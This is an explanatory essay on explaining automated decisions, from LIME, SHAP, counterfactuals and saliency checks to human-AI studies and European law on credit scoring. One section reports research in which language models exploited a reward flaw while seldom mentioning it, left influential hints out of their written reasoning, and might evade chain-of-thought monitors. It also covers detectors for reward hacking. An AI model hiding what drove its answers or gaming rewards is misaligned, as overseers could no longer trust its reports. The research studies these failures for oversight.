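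In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers examined the internal calculations of a Claude model as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two. When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from text written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

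The formula for fidelity doesn't work here either, because a paragraph of text makes no predictions to compare with the model's. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found a way round this. They had other AI models predict how a language model would answer a slightly different question, with and without its explanation of the original answer. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

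(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. The models' own explanations also helped predictors more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. But between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to drive on, and explained that it avoids active intervention when the numbers are equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men, although the numbers were still equal.

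Researchers disagree about whether language models have special access to their own workings. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to explain themselves did so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) are sceptical in *Can LLMs Introspect?* because, in some well-known tests where models seemed to report on their internal states, simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well or better. This dispute probably matters less to the refused applicant than the rate of misleading explanations, which is too high for anyone to rely on an explanation without checking it.

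*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more limited role for language models, as "communicative interfaces" that put the results of more faithful methods into plain words. "Interface" has a narrower meaning here than in the 2018 definition. Because a language model may omit causes or make them up, the paper recommends verifying its translation. In the loan case, the bank would compare each letter with the analysis behind it before sending it.

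## How explanations are produced, and whether they are accurate

To explain its loan refusals, the bank can switch to a model that people can read, or keep the neural network and use a separate method to work out what drove each refusal. The best-known of these methods are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. They give different types of answer, and it is hard to tell whether an answer is accurate.

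### Models simple enough to read

The four-weight loan formula needs no separate explanation, and neither does a short decision tree or a list of a few rules. An additive model is more flexible but still readable. It has one curve for each fact, and the score is the sum of the curves' heights. For example, the curve for debts might stay flat up to 30% of income and then climb steeply, which a single weight could not express. A loan officer could read this curve off a chart.

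Such charts can reveal mistakes that an accuracy figure does not. Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained an additive model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The model gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. Asthmatics in the records had died less often because hospitals had treated them more intensively, so a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger. Because asthma had its own term in the model, the researchers could see the problem and correct it, whereas with a neural network they would have had to suspect the problem before they could find it.

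### LIME: a simple model of one decision

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, builds a small stand-in that only has to match the black box near one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any model, since it needs only the model's outputs. For our applicant, the bank would take these steps:

1. Make several thousand variants of the application, each of which keeps some of the 150 facts and replaces the others with typical values.
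2. Run every variant through the network and record the predicted risk.
3. Give each variant a weight according to how close it is to the real application.
4. Fit a linear formula to the weighted results, using no more than, say, five facts.

The five weights in that formula are the explanation. They might show that the missed payment raised the predicted risk most, followed by the debts.

The formula for LIME in the previous section had two parts, L for the mismatch with the black box and Ω for complexity. In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues tested,

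L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z is a variant, f(z) is the network's output for it, z′ records which facts the variant kept, and g(z′) is the linear formula's output. The closeness weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the real application and σ is a width that the user chooses. A variant at half that width gets a weight of 0.78, and one at twice the width gets 0.02, so errors on distant variants hardly count. Ω is zero for formulas with up to five facts and infinite for longer ones, which rules them out.

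LIME can reveal that a model is right for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that sorted messages from internet discussion groups by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The program was 94% accurate on messages it had not seen in training, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A program that relied on this pattern would do badly on text from other sources.

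The method's main weakness is that a straight-line formula may not fit the network's behaviour, even close to the case being explained. If a missed payment matters only for people with high debts, no single weight for missed payments can describe its effect. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the formula fits the network on the variants and showing the user the result, which seems the least a bank should do. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that LIME also depends on a random sample of variants, so a second run may produce different weights and could give an applicant a different main reason for the same refusal.

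### SHAP: dividing the result among the facts

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a team's winnings among its players according to what each contributed. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the facts about a case as the players and the model's output as the winnings.

A model might give each applicant an approval score based only on income and debt. For one applicant, its best guess is 0.50 with neither fact, 0.40 with only income, 0.30 with only debt, and 0.10 with both. Together, the two facts lower the score by 0.40, and SHAP divides that drop between them. Each fact's apparent contribution depends on which one is added first, so SHAP averages its contributions over both orders.

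| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income first, then debt | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 | 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30 |
| Debt first, then income | 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20 | 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 |
| Average | −0.15 | −0.25 |

Income contributes −0.15 and debt −0.25, which add up to −0.40.

The general formula for the contribution of fact i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

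The sum covers every set S of facts that leaves out i. M is the total number of facts, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the model's expected output when it has only the facts in S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the facts in which exactly the facts in S come before i. The last bracket is the change in expected output from adding fact i to S. With two facts, there are two possible sets S, and the share for each is one half.

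Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up one number per fact, only SHAP has these three properties: the contributions add up to the model's output, a missing fact contributes nothing, and a fact's contribution doesn't fall if the model changes so that the fact matters more. The proof is a good reason to prefer SHAP to other ways of dividing the output, but it doesn't show that dividing the output among separate facts is a good way to explain it.

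The example with two facts shows why it may not be. Income alone lowers the score by 0.10 and debt alone by 0.20. Their combination lowers it by another 0.10, and SHAP assigns half of that to each fact. Without the income information, the score would rise by 0.20, from 0.10 to 0.30, because the effect of the combination would disappear too. Someone who sees −0.15 next to income might expect a rise of only 0.15.

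In practice, the bank can only estimate each fact's contribution, because a network that uses 150 facts has more than 10^45 possible sets of them. To estimate it, the bank needs the network's output when some facts, such as the applicant's debts, are missing, and most networks can't handle gaps. The usual solution is to fill in debts from other borrowers and average the results. This is only correct if the facts are independent of each other. If they aren't, some of the artificial applicants will be nearly impossible, such as someone with no loans who spends 60% of income on loan repayments.

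For a linear formula with independent facts, SHAP is exact and easy to calculate because each contribution is the weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose the average applicant spends 25% of income on debts, has missed 0.3 payments and has held a job for six years. In the four-weight formula, our applicant scores −1, compared with −2.42 for the average applicant. The debts contribute 4 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 0.60, the missed payment 0.6 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.42, and the short time in the job −0.1 × (2 − 6) = 0.40.

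### Counterfactuals: the smallest change that would alter the decision

An applicant can learn from a counterfactual explanation what would have led to approval, which a list of contributions doesn't show. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a person who was refused a loan because their income was £30,000 and would have been approved at £45,000. The explanation reveals nothing about the model's inner workings, which they consider an advantage because most people could make little use of such details and companies want to keep them secret.

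The bank can search for such a case by looking for an altered application x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ · (f(x′) − target)² + distance(x, x′)

The first term pushes the network's output towards the target, and the second keeps the altered application close to the real one. The number λ determines how strictly the output must match the target.

With the four-weight formula, no search is necessary. The bank's 20% limit corresponds to a score of about −1.39, so our applicant has to lower the score of −1 by 0.39. Any one of these changes would be enough:

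- debts at about 30% of income instead of 40%
- no missed payment instead of one
- almost six years in the job instead of two

Which of these changes is smallest depends on how the bank compares percentages, payments and years. A common approach is to divide each change by the amount that applicants typically differ. If applicants typically differ by 10 percentage points for debts, one missed payment and five years in a job, the changes come to 0.97, 1 and 0.77. The "closest" answer is therefore to stay in the job for almost four more years. This is poor advice, especially as the missed payment will drop out of the two-year record long before then.

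Wachter and colleagues accept that the smallest change is not always the most useful. They recommend giving people several counterfactuals and considering which facts those people can change, but someone still has to choose which counterfactuals to give.

Counterfactuals are easier to check than the output of LIME or SHAP, because the bank only has to run the altered application through the model. But an applicant who makes the changes described in a correct counterfactual may still be refused, because the bank may have retrained the model, or because paying off debts may have used up savings that counted in the applicant's favour.

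### Heat maps that ignore the model

For images, an explanation is usually a heat map, or saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to the result. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that how convincing a map looks is a very weak test of its accuracy. For example, a map may look convincing because it highlights the bird in a photograph of a bird.

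In the first test, the researchers replaced a network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output down to the input, and made a new map at each stage. This destroys what the network has learned, so an accurate map should change a great deal. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a shirt might be labelled "shoe". They trained a network on these images until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the right ones.

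The gradient method, which shows how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly, and GradCAM, which works from a late layer of the network, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the output back to the pixels, failed, as did its combination with GradCAM. In the first test, the maps from the two failed methods hardly changed however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues scrambled. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without any learning. A doctor who used such a map to check a diagnosis would mostly see the outlines in the scan.

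A third group of methods, including integrated gradients, gave mixed results. The outline of the bird stayed visible after much of the scrambling, but the signs changed, so that areas that had counted for the answer now counted against it. A person looking at the maps could easily have missed this change, but when signs were included, the correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost immediately.

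*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the outcome of the checks depends on the task. It modified the tests to use pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. This is a fair objection to rejecting a method outright, since in a picture with one object there may be little else for any map to highlight. But a hospital cannot assume that its scans resemble the pictures on which a method works, so the checks are still worth running on its own model.

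### Methods that disagree about the same decision

A bank could use several explanation methods and check whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. One described a loan refusal in which a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

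Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. Among other things, they measured the share of top facts that two explanations have in common. If two explanations each list five facts and three are the same, the agreement is 60%. Stricter measures also require the facts to be in the same order or have the same sign.

For a neural network trained on criminal records with seven facts per person, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the facts in partly opposite orders for a number of defendants. Agreement was generally lower for 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 facts each, and lowest for news articles, where most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely on which patches of a picture mattered, with a correlation of 0.90, while two methods that rate single pixels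 had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. The methods also disagreed about logistic regression, the type of model the four-weight formula belongs to, and the formula shows how that can happen. A gradient-based method gives time in the job a value of −0.1, because each extra year lowers the risk. SHAP gives it +0.40, because our applicant has spent less time in the job than average, which raised the risk. Both numbers are correct despite their opposite signs, because the first measures the effect of an extra year and the second measures the effect of this applicant's difference from the average. A letter that doesn't explain which of these it reports will mislead its reader.

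How people deal with disagreement between explanations is more worrying. Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. A company could therefore easily choose the explanation it likes best. Krishna and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that a developer can design a biased model so that some explanation methods make it look harmless.

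### Measures of accuracy that disagree

One way to choose between explanations is to measure which is most accurate. Researchers often call this accuracy faithfulness, or fidelity, and have proposed many ways to measure it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that three of the standard measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

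Two of the measures apply to explanations that name the most important facts. Sufficiency is how far the score falls when the model is given only those facts, and a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when those facts are removed, and a large fall is good. Suppose a network gives our applicant a refusal score of 0.90, based on debts, missed payments and income. One explanation names the debts and another names income.

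| | Debts | Income | Better explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score with only this fact | 0.70 | 0.60 | |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.30 | Debts |
| Score without this fact | 0.88 | 0.80 | |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.02 | 0.10 | Income |

This can happen when debts and missed payments carry much of the same information. Removing the debts then makes little difference, because the missed payments take their place, whereas nothing replaces income.

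The third measure, infidelity, applies to explanations that give each fact a number. Evaluators change the facts in many small ways, use the numbers to predict how the score will change each time, and average the squared errors of the predictions.

Checking whether the contributions add up to the change in the model's output does not show whether a SHAP explanation is accurate. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a method designed to make them add up will always pass this check. In the example with income and debt, an explanation that attributed the entire drop of 0.40 to income and none to debt would also pass.

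Another weakness of many of the measures is that they delete or replace facts. The model's training may not have included such altered cases, so its response to them may be a poor guide to how it treats real ones. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for faithfulness. The explanation must predict what happens when someone changes the input, and the changes must be of a type the model was trained to handle. Few existing networks meet the second condition, because their developers did not train them with explanations in mind.

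Shanklin and colleagues think that faithfulness, the general idea of accurately representing a model, leaves three choices open: which altered cases to compare with the real one, what counts as a good result in each comparison, and how to combine the results. In their view, the purpose of the explanation should guide these choices. They apply this view to a procedure that an American bank has proposed for choosing the reasons in its refusal letters, using a version of SHAP. They find that the setting supports some of the procedure's choices but leaves others unjustified.

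This approach seems right, because an applicant who wants to know what to fix needs comparisons with changes that people can make, while a regulator looking for discrimination may care most about what happens when the postal code is removed. A bank that reports its explanations are "90% faithful" therefore also has to say which measure it used and why that measure suits the people who receive the letters.

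### Whether a readable model is less accurate

The bank would avoid all of these difficulties if it used a model that people could read. The usual objection is that such a model would be less accurate. Lundberg and Lee wrote in 2017 that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets, and described a tension between accuracy and interpretability.

Rudin calls this trade-off a myth for many problems that use tabular data, where each column has a clear meaning, such as income or age. She argues that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on such data once someone has prepared it carefully. Her best-known example is COMPAS, which may draw on more than 130 facts. Three rules based on age, sex and the number of past offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS on data from a county in Florida.

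Caruana and colleagues found something similar in the pneumonia study. Their best additive model separated high-risk from low-risk cases slightly better than a random forest, which is a black box made of many decision trees. The additive model scored 0.86 on a common measure of this ability, and the random forest scored 0.85.

Rudin also argues, more theoretically, that if many different models fit a set of data almost equally well, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple. This is plausible for problems such as predicting arrests or loan defaults, where much depends on events that no model can foresee, so extra complexity does little to improve predictions. The argument doesn't guarantee that every table of data has a simple model that fits well, and finding the best one can take a lot of computing.

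Small differences in accuracy can also matter. If a bank handles 100,000 applications a year, a model that is one percentage point less accurate gets 1,000 more decisions wrong. It makes sense for the bank to build both types of model and compare them on its own data. If the readable model is as accurate, the black box is difficult to justify. If it is slightly less accurate, the bank has to weigh the extra mistakes against those that will go unfound in the black box because nobody can read it.

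Rudin's claim is much weaker for images. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a short formula based on pixels would be neither accurate nor informative. *This Looks Like That* (2018), by Rudin and others, offers a partial solution. It describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of the photographs it learned from. The network was about as accurate as comparable standard networks. A person can see which wings it matched, but not how it judged them to be similar, so it is easier to understand than a standard network but still not transparent.

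The gap is very large for language tasks. Nobody has written a short list of rules that can hold a conversation or write a program, and the models that can have billions of weights. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* tries to make language models readable during training, but the result is still a large network with only some readable parts. For now, anyone who wants a chatbot's abilities has to use a black box and rely on uncertain methods to explain it.

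### Whether written reasoning reflects what drove the answer

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text could be the best explanation, since it comes before the decision and anyone can read it. It is useful as an explanation only if it includes what drove the answer.

Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning is accurate in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly caused the change, so accurate reasoning should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Further training with rewards for correct answers at first increased how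 often Claude mentioned the hint, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

The Anthropic team also trained models on tasks with a deliberate flaw that let them earn full marks for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. The equivalent in the loan case would be a model that refuses applicants because of a branch manager's note in their file, but writes an explanation that attributes the refusal to their debts.

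Those models are now old, and the hints were easy to use without any written reasoning. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that the second point matters a lot, because when a task is so hard that a model has to work through it in writing, the text must contain much of the real process, and it is difficult for the model to hide what it is doing. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about a long calculation than about a quick judgement, and a loan decision is probably closer to a quick judgement.

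This defence is weaker for the newest models, because they can do more without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. He adds that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Written reasoning may therefore reveal less about models as they improve.

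### Reading a model's internal activity

The alternative is to look at the network's internal calculations. Researchers call this field interpretability, although the models they study were not designed to be readable. As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Researchers try to find out what these numbers represent.

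*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent method for turning a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, into plain English. One copy of the model writes a description of the activations, and a second copy tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry as much information as possible. On a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the reconstructions scored 0.6 to 0.8.

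The descriptions can show more than the model's answer does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyme, ending in "grab it". The description mentioned a rabbit before the model had begun the second line. The researchers replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, turned the edited text back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model finished the rhyme with a mouse or a house. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible description alone, because it shows that the activity affected the output.

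The method also helped the team trace a fault. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began. This led them to training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

However, the descriptions contain invented details. For a text about a royal dynasty, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right and that claims are more reliable when they recur over several neighbouring words. They use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they check by other means. A bank would have to do the same, because a refusal letter that cited an invented missed payment would be worse than no explanation.

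Familiar explanation methods work only partly on a model's internal activity. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used SHAP to rate 116 "features", patterns of activation extracted from a language model, then strengthened each feature and measured the effect on the output. In the test with a linear classifier, SHAP's ratings of how much each feature mattered correlated at 0.26 with the measured effects. For the direction of the effect, SHAP's correlation was about zero, while the classifier's own weights reached 0.41. SHAP therefore gave a rough idea of which features mattered, but not of whether they pushed the output up or down.

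Detecting a specific behaviour is easier than explaining a model. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies cheating on a task to get a high score, and detectors that pick it up while the model runs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that single neurons, the smallest units of a network, generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Such detectors can flag a problem without giving a reason that could be explained to someone in writing.

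Several large research teams have changed their goals accordingly. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was moving from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks towards practical problems. A year later, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, from trying to explain networks fully to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. He writes that explaining all of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while turning its internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already bases some monitors for deployed models on such tools, but does not consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

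Some researchers still pursue full explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In the last layer of one older image model, almost no neurons made sense to people, but after ordinary improvements to the model's design, at least 99% of them did. Cammarata believes that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights. He calls this a working hypothesis, and he has a commercial interest in it because his company sells interpretability tools. Even if he is right about single neurons, explaining why a model refused an applicant would still require working out how thousands of neurons combined to produce that decision, and then making the answer short enough to read.

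## Whether people understand explanations, and when the law entitles them to one

An explanation has to be understandable as well as accurate, and researchers can only find out whether people understand it by testing it on them. Most of their experiments put participants in the position of the loan officer, who makes the decision with advice from a model. The law on explanations mainly concerns the applicant, who has no part in the decision and wants to know why it was made.

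### Understanding a model, trusting it and deciding well with it

An explanation alongside the network's figure of 27% may help the loan officer understand the network better and guess what it would predict for the next applicant. It may also lead the officer to trust the network more. Neither effect guarantees better decisions, which require following the network when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

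Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured these outcomes separately in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants used a model to help estimate the prices of New York apartments. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, and only the presentation of the model differed. The model used either two facts about each apartment (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and its weights were either shown or hidden.

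In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it better. They also reported more confidence in it than people with the eight-fact black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices. They did not follow the model more closely in either experiment, although doing so would have helped them, because on ordinary apartments the model alone was more accurate than the people who adjusted its predictions.

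The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who could see that weight corrected the price less than people with a black box did, although one would expect seeing it to help them notice the problem.

The likely reason is that the weights distracted them from the odd layout. In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they saw any model, and those who then saw the weights corrected the mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the odd layout almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the weights. People who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, which suggests that a fully visible model can still be too complicated to help.

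The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's advice. Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees the model predict $1 million and then settles on $950,000 has moved three quarters of the way, a "weight of advice" of 0.75. This measure did not differ meaningfully between the two-fact model with visible weights and the eight-fact black box.

### Explanations that persuade people of wrong answers

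Many studies had found that people make better decisions when a model explains its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the models in these studies were usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow the model would have raised their scores. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the model's help 75%, and the model alone 87%, so leaving the decisions to the model would have given the most accurate results.

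Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the model did about equally well, and tested 1,626 people on them. The tasks were judging whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some participants saw the model's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as words that LIME or an expert had highlighted.

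On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the model's confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of its main answer. On the other two tasks, people and the model also did better together, but explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

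On the beer reviews, more participants nevertheless found the AI's help useful when it came with the best explanations than when they saw just the model's confidence (70% versus 57%). An expert had written these explanations, which also gave reasons for the other answer when the model's confidence was low. A company that tested its explanations with a satisfaction survey could easily conclude that they improved decisions when they hadn't.

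### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of wrong advice by making people think before they accepted it. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in each and chose a replacement. A simulated AI, set to be right 75% of the time, suggested an answer and gave the carbohydrate reduction and similarity in flavour as its reasons.

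Some people saw the suggestion and reasons at once. Others saw the suggestion only after making a first decision, which they could then change, after waiting 30 seconds, or after clicking a button. The table shows how often the 199 people in the analysis picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Explanation at once | Made to think first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
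| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its explanation at once followed its advice 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people who had to think first. Even those who thought first did much worse than if they had never seen the wrong advice. Over all the meals, making people think first did not improve results, and both groups were less accurate than the AI alone.

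The designs that best helped people resist wrong advice also tended to be the ones they liked and trusted least. Most of the benefit went to participants who said they enjoyed thinking hard. A bank could ask its loan officers to write down their own judgement before they see the network's figure, but some would probably dislike this and others would probably treat it as a formality.

All three studies used paid online workers on short tasks with little at stake. A loan officer knows more about loans than these workers knew about carbohydrates, and may be more careful. But an officer who has seen the network be right many times may have stopped checking it.

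### Pooled results and trials with language models

Results are similar in reviews that pool many experiments. Max Schemmer and colleagues (2022) found that people given AI advice with explanations did better than people without AI, but no better than people given the advice without explanations. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

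Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people and AI working together produced gains on tasks where people were better than the AI and losses where the AI was better. Most of the systems in these experiments were much weaker than today's. As models improve, they will presumably be better than people at more tasks, and a person who overrules the model on those tasks will usually make the result worse. Explanations would then have to help people find a small number of mistakes, which is harder than helping them find many.

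A language model can answer follow-up questions, which should make its explanations easier to understand. Gaole He and colleagues (2025) compared a conversational explanation system with a dashboard of charts. People understood the AI better and trusted it more with the conversational system. But with either system they relied too much on the AI, following its advice even when it was wrong, and using language models to run the conversation made this worse.

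Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with language models' answers to factual questions. When the model added an explanation, people relied more on both correct and incorrect answers. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. In an earlier experiment with 404 people answering medical questions, Kim and colleagues (2024) began some of the system's answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". People agreed with those answers less and were right more often. Expressing uncertainty may therefore help more than giving reasons, at least if the model does so when its answers are likely to be wrong.

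### When explanations do help

The exception in Bansal and colleagues' results was on the book reviews, where explaining the model's main answer improved people's accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Most of the model's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, so participants could see that the highlighted words did not support the answer. They may also have learned from these obvious mistakes to rely on the model less.

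Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that people follow wrong advice partly because checking it takes effort, so an explanation should help when it makes checking much easier than doing the task. In their five studies, 731 people had to find their way through mazes. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made mistakes easy to spot.

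This condition is difficult to meet in lending. No explanation lets the loan officer check whether the applicant will default, because nobody knows yet. The officer can check whether the facts behind the figure are correct and whether anything important is missing from them. An explanation that names a missed payment in March is useful because the officer can look it up, but the officer would probably miss that payment in a list of 150 contributions to the figure.

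Applicants refused by a bank are in a better position to use an explanation than advisers' clients are, because they know their own finances, have a strong reason to look for errors, and are unlikely to be persuaded too easily that the refusal was right. None of these experiments tested whether explanations help people contest decisions, so the evidence that explanations often fail advisers' clients is a weak argument against a legal right to an explanation for people whom a system has refused.

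### The dispute over the European right

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

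Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask an organisation whether it makes such decisions about them and, if so, for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Neither article mentions an explanation. The word appears only in recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble. Recitals help courts interpret the law but are not binding.

This led to a long argument among legal scholars. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi (2017) wrote that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of a specific decision. Lawmakers had put the explanation in the preamble but left it out of the binding text, apparently on purpose. Wachter and her colleagues also read "logic involved" and "envisaged consequences" as referring to how a system works in general, which an organisation could describe before making any decision. On this reading, the bank could tell the applicant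 that it considers debts and missed payments without saying which of them led to the refusal.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles (2017) replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that the line between a system and its decisions was so clear. A full account of the system explains each refusal when the system is the four-weight formula, but not when it is a neural network.

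### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

Companies can easily avoid a right that covers only fully automated decisions if one calculates a score and another acts on it. The CJEU (2023), the European Union's highest court, dealt with this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about her score. The agency described its method in broad terms but would not disclose the factors or their weights, and said its customers made the decisions.

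The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants would usually be unable to get the explanation they were entitled to, because the agency would have no duty to explain the score and the bank could rarely do so.

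The ruling also settled that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the affected person never objects.

In the loan case, who has to explain the score depends on who runs the model. If the software company calculates the 27% from the applicant's data and sends it to the bank, the company is in SCHUFA's position and has to explain the score. If the bank runs the model itself, the bank has to explain it, but might argue that its loan officer makes the decision. The Court's reasoning about scores that play a determining role suggests that this argument would fail if the officer nearly always followed the figure. However, the Court was ruling on a case with two separate companies and did not address a bank that runs its own model.

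### What an explanation must contain

In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month mobile contract because of an automated credit assessment. The company that produced the assessment told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent indicated that her credit was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had apparently found that she could not afford the contract.

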